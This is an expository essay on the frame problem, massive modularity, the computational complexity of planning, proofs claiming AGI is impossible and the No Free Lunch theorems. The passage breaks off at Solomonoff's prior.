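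Other researchers kept the assumption but rejected Fodor's claim that central processes are unencapsulated. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby held that natural selection had equipped the mind with many specialised mechanisms, including one for detecting people who cheat in social exchanges. *Modularity in cognition* (Barrett and Kurzban, 2006) recounts how Cosmides, Tooby and others extended modularity from perception to reasoning, judgement and decision making, a view known as massive modularity. *In defense of massive modularity* (Sperber, 2001) calls its own version of this view "an extremist thesis".

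Peter Carruthers, a philosopher who shared Fodor's worry about intractable search, tried to explain in *On Fodor's Problem* (2003) how a mind made entirely of modules could think flexibly. He proposed that sentences of natural language combine the outputs of different modules, as "the food is left of the blue wall" combines information about colour and layout. He also suggested that another mechanism generates new sentences as suppositions, which people evaluate with the principles they already use to judge testimony and interpret speech. Carruthers thought that such a system could be tractable. If he was right, specialised modules can together produce flexible thought, so the argument for specialisation does not show that the whole system has to be narrow.

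In *So how does the mind work*, Pinker rejected a different part of Fodor's case. Fodor used science as his model of how people form beliefs, but science is the cumulative work of a whole community over millennia. One person's common sense achieves much less, so the gap between people and computational models may be illusory. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that everyday thinking reliably takes account of everything relevant. But people do sometimes make distant connections, and a theory of thinking still has to explain how they do so.

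### Sleeping dogs and fridgeons

McDermott proposed in 1987 that programs should "let sleeping dogs lie" by updating only what an action changes, as STRIPS did, and ignoring everything else. Most symbolic programs adopted some version of this strategy.

The strategy works well once the program has found the facts that need updating, but it may overlook an indirect effect, such as the movement of a spoon inside a cup. Fodor asked how the robot could ever know that it had considered everything important. He called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". No practical system can be certain that it has missed nothing, and neither can a person, but a useful robot does need to notice such effects most of the time, or at least the dangerous ones, like those involving the bomb.

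Fodor also attacked the assumption that most things stay the same when someone acts. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" at a given time if and only if his fridge is switched on at that time. Switching the fridge off then changes a property of every particle in the universe. A program can represent this easily, with one sentence stating that every particle is a fridgeon exactly when the fridge is on. But it is difficult to justify the sleeping-dog strategy by saying that most properties do not change, because whether that is true depends on which properties the program counts.

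The philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised a similar difficulty for induction in 1954. He defined "grue" as a predicate true only of green things before some future time t and only of blue things after it. Every green emerald examined so far is also grue, so the same observations support both the prediction that emeralds will be green after t and the prediction that they will be blue. Anyone would choose green, but the observations alone don't justify this choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, like induction, the assumption that things stay as they are works only with the right predicates.

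A reasoner therefore needs to prefer properties like "green" and "in the cupboard" to properties like "grue" and "fridgeon". People evidently have this preference, and they apply it to kitchens, emeralds and almost everything else. Fodor's example is good evidence that a system with no preferences would fail, but it gives no reason to think that each domain needs its own preferences.

### Bounded rationality

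Another reply is that critics of AI expect too much of a reasoner. McDermott noted that people often fail to foresee the consequences of their actions even when they have all the information they need. Herbert Simon had argued in the 1950s that people have bounded rationality, meaning that they lack the time and mental capacity to find the best option and so settle for the first one that is good enough. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson applied a similar idea to relevance. In their theory, information is more relevant the more it changes what a person can conclude and the less effort it takes to process. A mind that follows the easiest promising path and stops once the results are good enough does not have to examine everything.

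Fodor replied that limiting search doesn't solve the problem until someone explains where the limit should be. Wheeler turns this into a dilemma. If the system adjusts its shortcuts to the context, it must already be able to tell what is relevant in that context. If it uses the same shortcuts everywhere, there is no reason to expect the information it ignores to be irrelevant.

The second half of the dilemma is less convincing, because evolution or learning could have selected shortcuts that usually work. For example, a moving object is more likely than a motionless one to need an immediate response, so a habit of always looking first at moving objects is useful in many contexts, even though the person applies it without judging the context. The habit is fallible, as Simon would expect, because the person will miss some important things that keep still, but it doesn't confine them to one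 kind of task.

Appealing to evolution also raises a difficulty. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, examined how hard it would be for evolution to find a good modular mind. In their model, the organism perceives each situation as a string of n bits. Each module selects actions using only k of these bits, where k is much smaller than n, and different modules respond to different sets of situations. Rich and colleagues proved that finding a collection of modules whose actions are good enough on average is intractable in general. They did so by showing that a fast method for this task would also solve a well-known hard problem about covering a set with groups of three.

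By contrast, evolution could easily find a mind that compares all the available actions and takes the best, because a short program describes the procedure. But such a mind would take far too long to act. In this model, modularity therefore makes thinking fast by leaving the hard computation to evolution. The proof concerns worst-case hardness, so it does not rule out modular minds having evolved in the actual world. Rich and colleagues suggest that the world may be "friendly" in presenting problems that organisms can solve. But a defender of massive modularity who relies on this suggestion has to explain why a friendly world would not also help a general-purpose mind.

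### Tractable without encapsulation

The argument for specialisation depends most heavily on its first premise, that a process with access to everything must carry out an intractable search. The philosopher of cognitive science Richard Samuels disputed this premise in *The complexity of cognition* (2005), a paper on tractability arguments for massive modularity. Encapsulation limits what a process can ever consult. A process without that limit can still be fast if it has a good way of consulting only a little, because tractability depends on how much it actually consults on a given occasion.

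The usual example is a web search engine, which can find the pages that mention both "banana" and "mandolin", among several billion, in a fraction of a second. Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, explain that with a suitable data structure, search time grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. If a program keeps a billion items in a balanced tree, each comparison rules out about half of those remaining, so it can find any item in about 30 comparisons. Doubling the number of items adds one comparison.

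Shanahan and Baars also considered whether the difficulty might come from logic, because no program can determine, for every sentence of first-order logic (the standard logic of objects and their relations), whether it is a theorem. But this limit applies to any process that reasons in first-order logic, encapsulated or not, so it cannot explain why only unencapsulated processes would have difficulty.

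The search engine refutes the claim that access to a huge store is always too slow, but its user has already told it to look for bananas and mandolins. A reasoner would have to work out for itself that these are relevant to its task. An index also helps less when the relevant belief is not in memory but follows from several others combined, none of which looks relevant by itself. In the train example, a search for "train" and "late" might return timetables and weather reports but nothing about copper.

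In *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis* (1998), Samuels had earlier described a Library Model of the mind, in which general-purpose mechanisms use specialised bodies of knowledge, like books on different subjects. Expert systems had a similar division between domain rules and a reusable rule engine. Samuels argued that the two main arguments for massive modularity gave no reason to prefer it to the Library Model. In *Classical computationalism and the many problems of cognitive relevance* (2010), he also denied that relevance problems are grounds for abandoning the computational account of reasoning, a step Fodor had taken for central thought.

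Some defenders of massive modularity have weakened their idea of encapsulation. In *Moderately Massive Modularity*, Carruthers considered the possibility that a central module can access only beliefs involving its own concepts. Pinker denied that the specialisation he had in mind was encapsulation in Fodor's sense. These versions are more plausible, but Rich and colleagues observe that a theory without encapsulation loses its guarantee of tractability. Specialised parts may still be efficient, but there would no longer be a proof that a mind must consist of them.

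### Specialists with a shared workspace

Shanahan and Baars proposed a design in which many specialist processes run at the same time, each checking for its own kind of information, so no single process has to search for what is relevant. The specialists compete for access to a global workspace, which broadcasts the winner's information to all the others, and they can respond in the next round. Baars had introduced this architecture in 1988 as a theory of consciousness.

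Suppose a person looks at an inkblot and thinks of an elephant. A central process that checked for a face, then a butterfly, and so on might take a long time to get to elephants. In the workspace model, one specialist always checks for elephant-like shapes. It becomes active when the blot resembles one, and enters the workspace if its signal is strong enough. For instance, each specialist might compute a score for its own relevance, and the system would select the one with the highest score.

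Shanahan and Baars tested the idea against computer models of analogy, since analogy was Fodor's hardest case. One model, MAC/FAC ("many are called, few are chosen"), first compares the present situation with every memory using a crude filter that needs little computation, then compares the few best candidates in detail. If a separate processor handles each memory, the time needed depends on the size of the descriptions and not on the number of memories. Another model, ARCS, does less well because the time to set up its comparisons on an ordinary serial computer can grow as n²m⁴ in the worst case, where n is the number of memories and m is the size of the largest description. Ten times as many memories could then take a hundred times as long. Shanahan and Baars conceded that ARCS gives only modest support to their case.

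The MAC/FAC result shows that at least one kind of unencapsulated search is feasible given enough parallel hardware, but not that the search will find the right memory. A crude filter may reject a useful analogy for having little obvious similarity to the present situation, and a specialist may give itself too high a score. The workspace design explains how a system can consult many sources quickly, but the quality of its choices depends on the filters and scores, which someone has to design well or the system has to learn.

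The proposal also undermines the inference that a system made of specialised parts must itself be specialised. Every process in the workspace model except the competition is a specialist, yet the system can combine information from any of them. So someone could accept all four steps of the argument for specialisation and still aim to build a system with very broad abilities.

### Robots without a world model

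Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, avoided the relevance problem by building robots that had no explicit model of the world to keep up to date. His behaviour-based robots had layers of simple behaviours, each connecting sensors fairly directly to motors. One layer might steer the robot away from obstacles while another made it wander. When such a robot needs a cup, it uses its sensors to find it, instead of storing the cup's location and working out whether each action has changed it.

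Dreyfus approved of building robots without internal models, but objected that Brooks's robots "finesse rather than solve" the frame problem. They respond only to fixed features of their surroundings and cannot register a change in what a feature means. For example, a robot that always avoids obstacles treats a closed door and a person in need of help the same. Their designers had decided which features mattered when they built the sensors and connections, much as the designer of a chess program decides what to represent.

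Wheeler accepted part of this criticism and divided the problem in two. Within one context, he argued, special-purpose connections between perception and action can produce flexible behaviour. Moving between contexts is harder when there is no fixed list of them. For this he proposed systems in which the effect of each component continually depends on the effects of many others, so that the system can reorganise itself. Dreyfus preferred the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's account, in which past experience shapes the patterns of activity the brain tends to settle into, and these determine how an animal responds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Dreyfus did not explain how people work out what is relevant when they step back from a familiar situation. Neither proposal came with a machine that could handle an open-ended range of contexts.

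### Bias without narrowness

A reasoner with limited time has to favour some information before it has examined the rest. It can do this through, for example, a vocabulary without fridgeons, a filter for memories, or a brain shaped by experience. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa suggested in 1987 that emotions help people do this. As Seager explains the idea, emotions quickly draw attention to relevant features of the natural or social environment. Fear, for instance, makes a person notice the exits without first reviewing everything else in the room.

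Such a bias can be built in or learned. Encapsulation prevents a process from ever using information outside its store, however useful, whereas a bias only makes the process less likely to use it. A filter based on similarity, for example, excludes most of memory on each occasion but none of it permanently, so it can retrieve a recipe, a legal case or a chess position, depending on what the system is doing.

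A biased system will sometimes miss what matters, so the relevance problem is evidence against universal generality in any system with limited resources. It is much weaker evidence against breadth, which only requires biases that suit the wide range of tasks people do or value. In the 1990s, the No Free Lunch theorems formalised the need for bias in learning. Researchers now ask whether language models, which acquire their biases from vast amounts of text, still face the relevance problem.

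## The cost of planning as states and actions multiply, 1987 to 2024

A system that knows which facts matter to its task still has to decide what to do, and the number of situations and plans it might consider grows very quickly with the number of facts. Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s, called this the curse of dimensionality. Dynamic programming finds the best policy by working backwards. It calculates how good each state is when one step remains, uses those values to do the same for two steps, and so on. The method is reliable, but it has to calculate a value for every state.

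Suppose that the description of a household robot's surroundings contains 40 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the kitchen door is open, and that the robot has 50 actions. Every extra fact doubles the number of states, and every extra step multiplies the number of plans by 50:

- 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion states.
- 2⁴⁰ × 50 is about 55 trillion state-action pairs.
- 50¹⁰ is about 9.8 × 10¹⁶ plans of ten steps.

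A computer that checked a billion plans a second would take about three years to check every ten-step plan and about 7,700 years to check every twelve-step plan.

These numbers can be misleading, because the difficulty of a planning problem depends on how its facts and actions are connected as well as on how many there are. Suppose that the 40 facts fall into four groups of ten, and that each action depends on and changes facts in only one group. A planner can then solve each group separately and carry out the four plans one after another. Each group has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, so the planner has to consider only 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 group states and 50 × 1,024 = 51,200 state-action pairs, instead of 55 trillion pairs. If one action links two of the groups, the planner has to treat them as a single group of 20 facts. The total then rises to about a million states, still about a millionth of the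 original 1.1 trillion.

### Complexity classes

Complexity theorists classify yes-or-no problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. Three classes matter most for planning:

- P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n³.
- NP contains the problems for which a program can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes much longer.
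- PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

For an input of length n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Most theorists believe that the three classes are different, but nobody has proved it.

A problem is hard for a class if a fast way to solve it would give a fast way to solve every problem in the class. It is complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. Both terms describe worst-case difficulty. If P and PSPACE differ, no program can solve every instance of a PSPACE-complete problem in polynomial time, but a program might still solve most of the instances people care about.

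### What the agent can observe

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, studied planning when actions have uncertain results. In a Markov decision process, the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the action taken, and the agent wants a policy with the lowest expected cost. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the difficulty depends heavily on what the agent can observe:

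- If it always observes the full state, finding the best policy is P-complete. Polynomial-time methods such as dynamic programming already existed, and the new result implied that running many processors in parallel would probably not speed them up dramatically.
- If it observes the state only partly, the problem is PSPACE-complete.
- If it observes nothing, the problem is NP-complete.

Partial observation makes planning hard because the same observation can come from different states, so the best action may depend on everything the agent has observed so far. With two possible observations at each step, there are over a billion possible observation histories after 30 steps. An agent that observes nothing has only one history, so it has to choose a fixed sequence of actions. A program can check a proposed sequence quickly by tracking the probability of each state. *Complexity of Probabilistic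 Planning under Average Rewards* cites a 1999 proof by Madani and colleagues that, under partial observation and with an unlimited number of steps, no program can decide in every case whether a good enough policy exists.

The polynomial-time result for full observation assumes that the input lists every state, so the running time is polynomial in the number of states. The household robot has 1.1 trillion of them. Other researchers asked how hard planning is when the input is instead a short description of facts and actions.

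### STRIPS planning

A STRIPS description of the robot's 40 facts and 50 actions would fill only a page or two. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether such a problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete.

A program can do this with little memory by looking for the middle of a plan. To check whether a plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another, it tries every state as a possible midpoint and repeats the check on each half. With 40 facts there are at most 2⁴⁰ states, and a plan never needs to visit a state twice, so it needs fewer than 2⁴⁰ steps. The program therefore halves the length at most 40 times and stores only about 40 states at once. But trying all the midpoints would take far too long. To show that the problem is also hard for PSPACE, Bylander translated the elementary steps of a computer with limited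 memory into STRIPS actions. A planner that solved every STRIPS problem quickly could then quickly carry out any computation in PSPACE.

Bylander also looked for restrictions that would make planning easier. Limiting every action to two preconditions and two effects does not help, because the problem is still PSPACE-complete. If actions can only make facts true and never false, a plan needs at most one action per fact, and the problem becomes NP-complete. It can still be difficult to choose which facts to make true, because some actions may require a fact to be false. Bylander found three restrictions that guarantee a solution in polynomial time:

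- Each action changes only one fact and requires only that certain facts be true, never that any be false.
- Each action has at most one precondition, and the number of goals stays below a fixed limit.
- No action has any preconditions.

Means-ends analysis, the method of GPS, seems to work easily only when actions have no preconditions. A planner would need rules for indirect effects to deal with the ramification problem, and these rules can make planning PSPACE-complete even when no action has a precondition and each directly changes only one fact.

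Bylander called these results "not encouraging for domain-independent planning", in which a program accepts a description of any domain. He said they apply equally to reactive, hierarchical and case-based planners. But he was asking when a planner can solve every instance efficiently. He accepted that heuristic methods, which solve most instances but not all, are valid when partial or approximate solutions are enough.

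### Plans with uncertain effects

Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, studied planning problems that have short descriptions and actions with uncertain effects. They illustrated their definitions with the example of building a sandcastle. Digging produces a moat with probability 1/2. An attempt to build the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there is not.

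If the builder digs twice and then builds, there is a moat with probability 3/4, so the plan succeeds with probability 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.4375. A better plan is to dig up to three times, stop as soon as there is a moat, and then build. It succeeds with probability 0.46875 and takes 2.75 actions on average instead of 3. A plan that loops until the castle stands eventually succeeds with probability 1.

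With two facts, these calculations are easy. With 40 facts, an action sequence may lead to any of 1.1 trillion states, and even working out whether a given plan is likely enough to succeed is hard. Littman and colleagues proved that this problem is complete for PP, a class whose standard example asks whether most ways of assigning true and false to the variables of a formula make it true. Finding a good plan is harder still, and the difficulty depends on both the type of plan and the form of the input:

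| What the planner looks for | Input lists every state | Input is a short description |
|---|---|---|
| Any policy, with full observation | P-complete | EXP-complete |
| A short sequence of actions | NP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| A small plan with loops | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |

NP^PP, which lies between NP and PSPACE, contains the problems that a program could solve by guessing an answer and checking it with the help of PP computations. EXP contains the problems that a program can solve in exponential time. EXP is provably larger than P, so the case that Littman had earlier shown to be EXP-complete is intractable even if P, NP and PSPACE turn out to be the same.

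That case is hard partly because the best policy may be too long to write down. Looking only for small plans avoids this problem. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* reports a similar gain under partial observation, where limiting policy size reduces the difficulty from PSPACE-complete to NP^PP-complete. Littman and colleagues also mention early experiments in which random problems from PP behaved much like random problems from NP, which suggests that heuristics for NP problems might work for PP problems too.

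### Planning by sampling

In 1999 Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng published a planning method whose running time does not depend on the number of states. It needs a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a random next state with the right probability. From the present state, the program simulates each of the k actions C times. It repeats this from each resulting state until the tree of simulated outcomes is H steps deep. It then averages the rewards back up the tree and takes the action with the best estimate. After taking that action, it plans again from the new state, so it never has to compute a complete policy.

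The number of simulator calls is roughly (kC)ᴴ. With two actions, five samples of each and a horizon of four steps, this is 10⁴ = 10,000, whether the environment has a thousand states or 10¹⁰⁰. (A guarantee that the chosen action is nearly optimal requires many more samples than five, but this number does not depend on the number of states either.)

The amount of computation now depends mainly on the horizon. For the household robot, with 50 actions, five samples and ten steps, the program would need about 250¹⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10²³ calls, far more than its 55 trillion state-action pairs. Kearns, Mansour and Ng proved that any method that relies only on a simulator needs time exponential in the horizon in the worst case. Their work shows that a huge state space does not by itself make planning infeasible. But to plan far ahead, a system needs something besides a simulator, such as a good estimate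 of which actions are worth trying.

### Does hard planning favour specialised agents?

Goldfeder and colleagues, among others, infer from these results that only specialised agents are feasible, although they grant that planning is possible in practice. They argue that a general agent would have to solve arbitrary planning problems, which is intractable, while a specialised agent can restrict itself to easier ones.

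Narrow domains are not always easier, which is a problem for this inference. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a warehouse worker pushes boxes onto marked squares. The rules fit into a few lines, but Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that deciding whether a level has a solution is PSPACE-complete. In the worst case, then, solving Sokoban alone is as hard as STRIPS planning in general. Bylander mentions another example, Ratner and Warmuth's proof that finding the shortest solution to a sliding-tile puzzle is NP-hard if the board can be any size.

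Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis went further for processes that an agent can only partly observe. They showed that the agent probably cannot follow an optimal policy with a reasonable amount of time and memory per step, even if its designers have unlimited time to specialise it for one particular process.

Complexity results also concern families of problems that grow without limit. Standard 8 × 8 chess has a finite number of positions, so in theory a program could look up the best move for each one in a table. The table would be far too big to build, but that is because of the number of positions in chess, not because of a complexity class. Similarly, an engineer can't work out how long a particular planning problem with 40 facts will take to solve just from knowing that STRIPS planning is PSPACE-complete.

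The difficulty also often comes from demanding the best plan. In the blocks world, a traditional test domain, a robot rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, but finding a good plan is easy. The robot puts every block that is in the wrong position, or above one that is, on the table, then builds the required stacks from the bottom up. This moves each of these blocks at most twice, and any plan must move each at least once, so the plan is never more than twice as long as the shortest one. Most people would accept a plan of that length for a task such as tidying a room.

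Domain-independent planners provide more direct evidence. Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel's Fast-Forward, which did very well in an international planning competition in 2000, is given only a description of the facts, actions and goals. It estimates how far a state is from the goal by solving a simplified problem in which actions never make anything false. Bylander had noted that finding a plan for such a problem takes polynomial time if all preconditions are positive. Fast-Forward counts the actions in this plan and selects states with low counts.

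For example, in the puzzle for means-ends analysis, a robot in the study needs four actions to fetch the cup from the kitchen. In the simplified problem, the robot still counts as being in the study after it goes to the kitchen, so it doesn't need to go back and the estimate is three. That is one too low, but still useful for guiding the search.

Planners of this kind have solved many problems with far more states than any program could list. Hoffmann later showed that in many standard test domains an ideal version of the estimate leaves no local minima, which are non-goal states from which every way forward first looks worse. People designed most of these domains to resemble practical tasks such as delivering parcels, so the success does not extend to arbitrary problems. But practical tasks are the ones that matter for breadth, and the evidence suggests that many of them have a structure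 that one general method can exploit.

### What a specialist gains

Some planners in the competitions of 2000 and 2002 used advice that people had written for each domain, and they generally solved larger problems faster than the fully automatic ones. In the blocks world, for instance, a person can tell the planner never to build on a stack that it will have to take apart later. Several of these planners combined the advice with a general search program, so the same program could work in another domain with different advice. Specialisation gave them information that a broader system might also receive or learn.

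A general planner can find some of a problem's structure with little computation. It can find the four independent groups in the household robot's 40 facts by linking facts that occur in the same action and checking which ones end up connected. It can also read through the actions to check whether a problem satisfies one of Bylander's easy restrictions and, if so, switch to the fast method. A specialist for that class of problems would have little advantage beyond skipping the check.

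Where the planner cannot recognise the problem's structure, it can try several methods in turn. If it divides its time equally among 100 specialised methods, it will find a plan in at most about 100 times as long as the best method would take alone. This approach requires a quick way to check whether a proposed plan works. When effects are certain, the planner can run through the plan, but Littman and colleagues' results show that checking can itself be hard when effects are uncertain. The approach also fails if none of the 100 methods suits the problem.

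A factor of 100 in running time can matter a great deal to a user, even though it doesn't affect whether a problem is solvable in polynomial time. If a warehouse robot has a tenth of a second for each decision and the right method takes a twentieth, trying 100 methods for that long each would take five seconds, making the robot useless. A company with one kind of warehouse then has a good reason to buy a specialised planner, because it saves computing time. That reason becomes weaker as computers get faster or as general planners get better at choosing a method.

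If P and PSPACE are different, the planning results rule out a system with limited resources that always finds a plan when there is one. That is evidence against universal generality in its strictest form. But the results also apply to some very narrow systems, so they don't show that a broad system is infeasible where a narrow one would work. A specialist has an advantage if its domain is easy in a way that a general system would be slow to discover, and researchers have to establish this for each domain.

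### Can anyone model the brain?

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith gave a different argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs it as follows. Engineers could build a machine with human-level intelligence only by emulating the human brain in software, which would require a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour. But the brain is a complex system, and it is mathematically impossible to model complex systems in this way, so AGI is impossible.

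Landgrebe and Smith say that the usual statistical methods fail on complex systems because averaging a system's behaviour over space and time loses information, and because what the system does next depends on more than the last one or two steps. They apply this to language in particular, which they think an AGI must master. They hold that no one could collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any conversation.

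Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, replies that Landgrebe and Smith have not proved a mathematical impossibility. Their own example of one is the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop. It has been proved that no program can solve it, because assuming that one could leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof for complex systems. Their evidence is that existing mathematics cannot model these systems, and they rely on physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the claim that no future mathematics will. Rapaport points out that people before Newton and Leibniz might have said the same about physics.

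He also rejects the requirement for an accurate emulation. An AI system only has to achieve results within the human range, and may do so by different means. A balloonist can fly without calculating how each atom of gas in the balloon moves, and engineers build steam engines although the turbulence inside them is too complex to predict exactly. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof", but human drivers do not have it either. Rapaport thinks leaving things out may even be necessary, because an agent that tried to take account of everything could not act.

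His reply is convincing. The argument depends mainly on requiring an exact model, and people manage without exact models of the world or of one another. Nor does the argument support specialisation, since it would also count against some specialised systems. A self-driving car, for example, has to deal with traffic, pedestrians and weather, which are complex systems too. Rapaport observed in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably did produce appropriate responses to whole conversations, although he denied that it understood them.

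### Learning to behave like a person

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have the kind of proof that Landgrebe and Smith lacked. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like system by machine learning. She can sample as many error-free examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it, and she can use any learning method, even one not yet invented. The program she stores can be no longer than a limit K.

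Her target is modest. In each situation, some behaviours are human-like, and her program only has to choose one of these slightly more often than chance. Her method only needs a small probability of finding such a program. Both the program's advantage over chance and the probability of finding it may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n, where n is the number of bits in the description of a situation. For example, if n is 100 and one of two possible behaviours is human-like, it could be enough for the method to find, in one attempt out of a hundred, a program that chooses correctly 51% of the time.

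Van Rooij and colleagues' Ingenia Theorem states that no method can achieve even this in polynomial time. The proof uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Given a source of examples, the task is to tell which of two conditions it satisfies: either some short, fast program predicts every example correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than chance. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this task is intractable, on standard assumptions. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could apply it to examples from the source and test the resulting program on new ones. A program that did better than chance would mean that the source was predictable, and repeated failure would mean that it was not. She would then have solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so her method cannot exist.

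Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that claims of inevitable AGI are false, and that any human-like system built in the near future will be a "decoy" that fails in a vast number of situations. They extend this conclusion to single capacities such as language, reasoning and perception, so on their view a specialised system for human-like perception is as far out of reach as a general one. They also argue that engineers could not avoid the problem by building the parts separately, because if building and assembling the parts were both tractable, the whole task would be too. The only systems their theorem does not cover are those with a fixed and limited problem, such as a chess program.

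*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) replies that the examples in Dr. Ingenia's task come from human behaviour, while the proof lets them come from any source that a computer can sample quickly. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn from every such source, which computer scientists have known in outline since the 1980s. It does not show that no fast method can learn from human behaviour. As Guerzhoy notes, human chess moves follow the rules of chess, and photographs have a regular structure that random patterns of dots lack.

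Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by changing the task. Replacing "human-like behaviour" with "the correct label for a picture in ImageNet", a collection of photographs, leaves every step unchanged. But neural networks learned to label ImageNet pictures successfully in 2012. The proof would also apply to learning whether a picture is darker or brighter than average grey, which is trivial.

Van Rooij and colleagues could respond that Dr. Ingenia's perfect data and low target make her task easier than the real one, so if her task is intractable, the real one must be too. Guerzhoy answers that they also made her task harder in one way, by requiring her method to work for arbitrary sources. This seems right, so the theorem does not set a lower limit on how hard it is to learn from people.

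To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that it contains something unlearnable. One candidate is behaviour that depends on secret or scrambled information, such as messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key. Nobody can learn to predict these messages, but a system does not have to do this to be human-like in any interesting sense. Another candidate is people's ability to carry out almost any algorithm, including ones whose results are very hard to predict from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. If they use pen and paper, the intermediate steps might be part of the data and make the algorithm easier to learn.

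A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the assumptions a learner makes about likely patterns before it has any data. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet had an architecture well suited to photographs. A learner with equally suitable assumptions about human behaviour might succeed where a method designed for arbitrary sources would fail. Guerzhoy does not claim that such a learner exists, and he acknowledges that nobody has proved human behaviour is learnable either.

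## No Free Lunch theorems and universal learners, 1995 to 2026

In the mid-1990s David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist, proved that a learner needs an inductive bias. His No Free Lunch theorem states that all learners do equally well on unseen cases when averaged over all possible problems. In 1997 he and William Macready proved a similar theorem for optimisation, which states that all search methods that never try the same point twice are equally good at finding a high value when averaged over all possible functions.

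Many researchers have taken the No Free Lunch theorem as a reason to design a specialised learner for each problem. Hassabis also appealed to it in December 2025, when he granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree.

### A proof by counting

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021) illustrates the theorem with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are 2³ = 8 kinds. A learner has to predict which kinds are tasty.

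Suppose it has tried five kinds and all were tasty. There are then 2³ = 8 ways to label the other three. One learner expects the pattern to continue and predicts that all three will be tasty, while a contrary learner predicts that none will be.

| Tasty kinds among the three | Number of completions | Correct predictions, first learner | Correct predictions, contrary learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
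| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Over the eight completions, each learner makes 12 correct predictions, an average of 1.5 out of 3. Any other set of predictions has the same average, because each untried kind is tasty in four of the eight completions. This calculation doesn't depend on the five known labels, so the average is also 1.5 over all 2⁸ = 256 ways to label the eight kinds.

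Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Engineers often choose between algorithms by cross-validation, which means testing each one on data held back from training and keeping the best. Wolpert's conclusion implies that keeping the worst would work just as well on average.

The proof depends on giving every labelling the same weight. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that, on this assumption, someone who has seen a million 1s in a row should still consider 0 and 1 equally likely to come next. Sterkenburg and Grünwald regard equal weighting as an assumption that learning is impossible, and see no good reason to make it.

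In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert explained the role of the weights with a formula in which a learner's performance depends on the inner product of two lists of numbers. Each list has one entry for every function the learner might have to learn. One list describes the learner, and the other gives the probability of each function. A learner does well if it favours the functions that are likely to occur, but it gains nothing by favouring any of them if all are equally likely.

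Another version of the theorem, in a textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, does not require weighting all tasks equally. Every learner has some task on which it will probably do badly but another learner does perfectly. No learner is therefore best at everything, but the proof does not show how often such tasks come up.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that no algorithm that learns from data alone can be universal. Many standard algorithms also take a model as input, a set of hypotheses that a person has chosen to suit the problem. Learning theorists can then prove that such an algorithm makes good use of whatever model it receives. On this view, the algorithm can be completely general because the bias comes from the model.

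### Simplicity as a bias

If a learner needs some bias, the most useful would be one that suits many problems. The usual candidate is a preference for simplicity, which mathematicians define by program length. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it, in some fixed programming language. A string of a million 1s has low complexity because a short loop prints it.

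Most strings have no such short description. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ programs of at most n − k bits, so fewer than one string in 2ᵏ⁻¹ has a program at least k bits shorter than itself. For k = 20, this is fewer than one in 500,000. Almost all the problems in Wolpert's average therefore have hardly any pattern to learn.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a way of predicting that favours short programs. His prior, which is the probability of a string x before any data arrive, is

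$$P(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p) = x*} 2^{-|p|}$$

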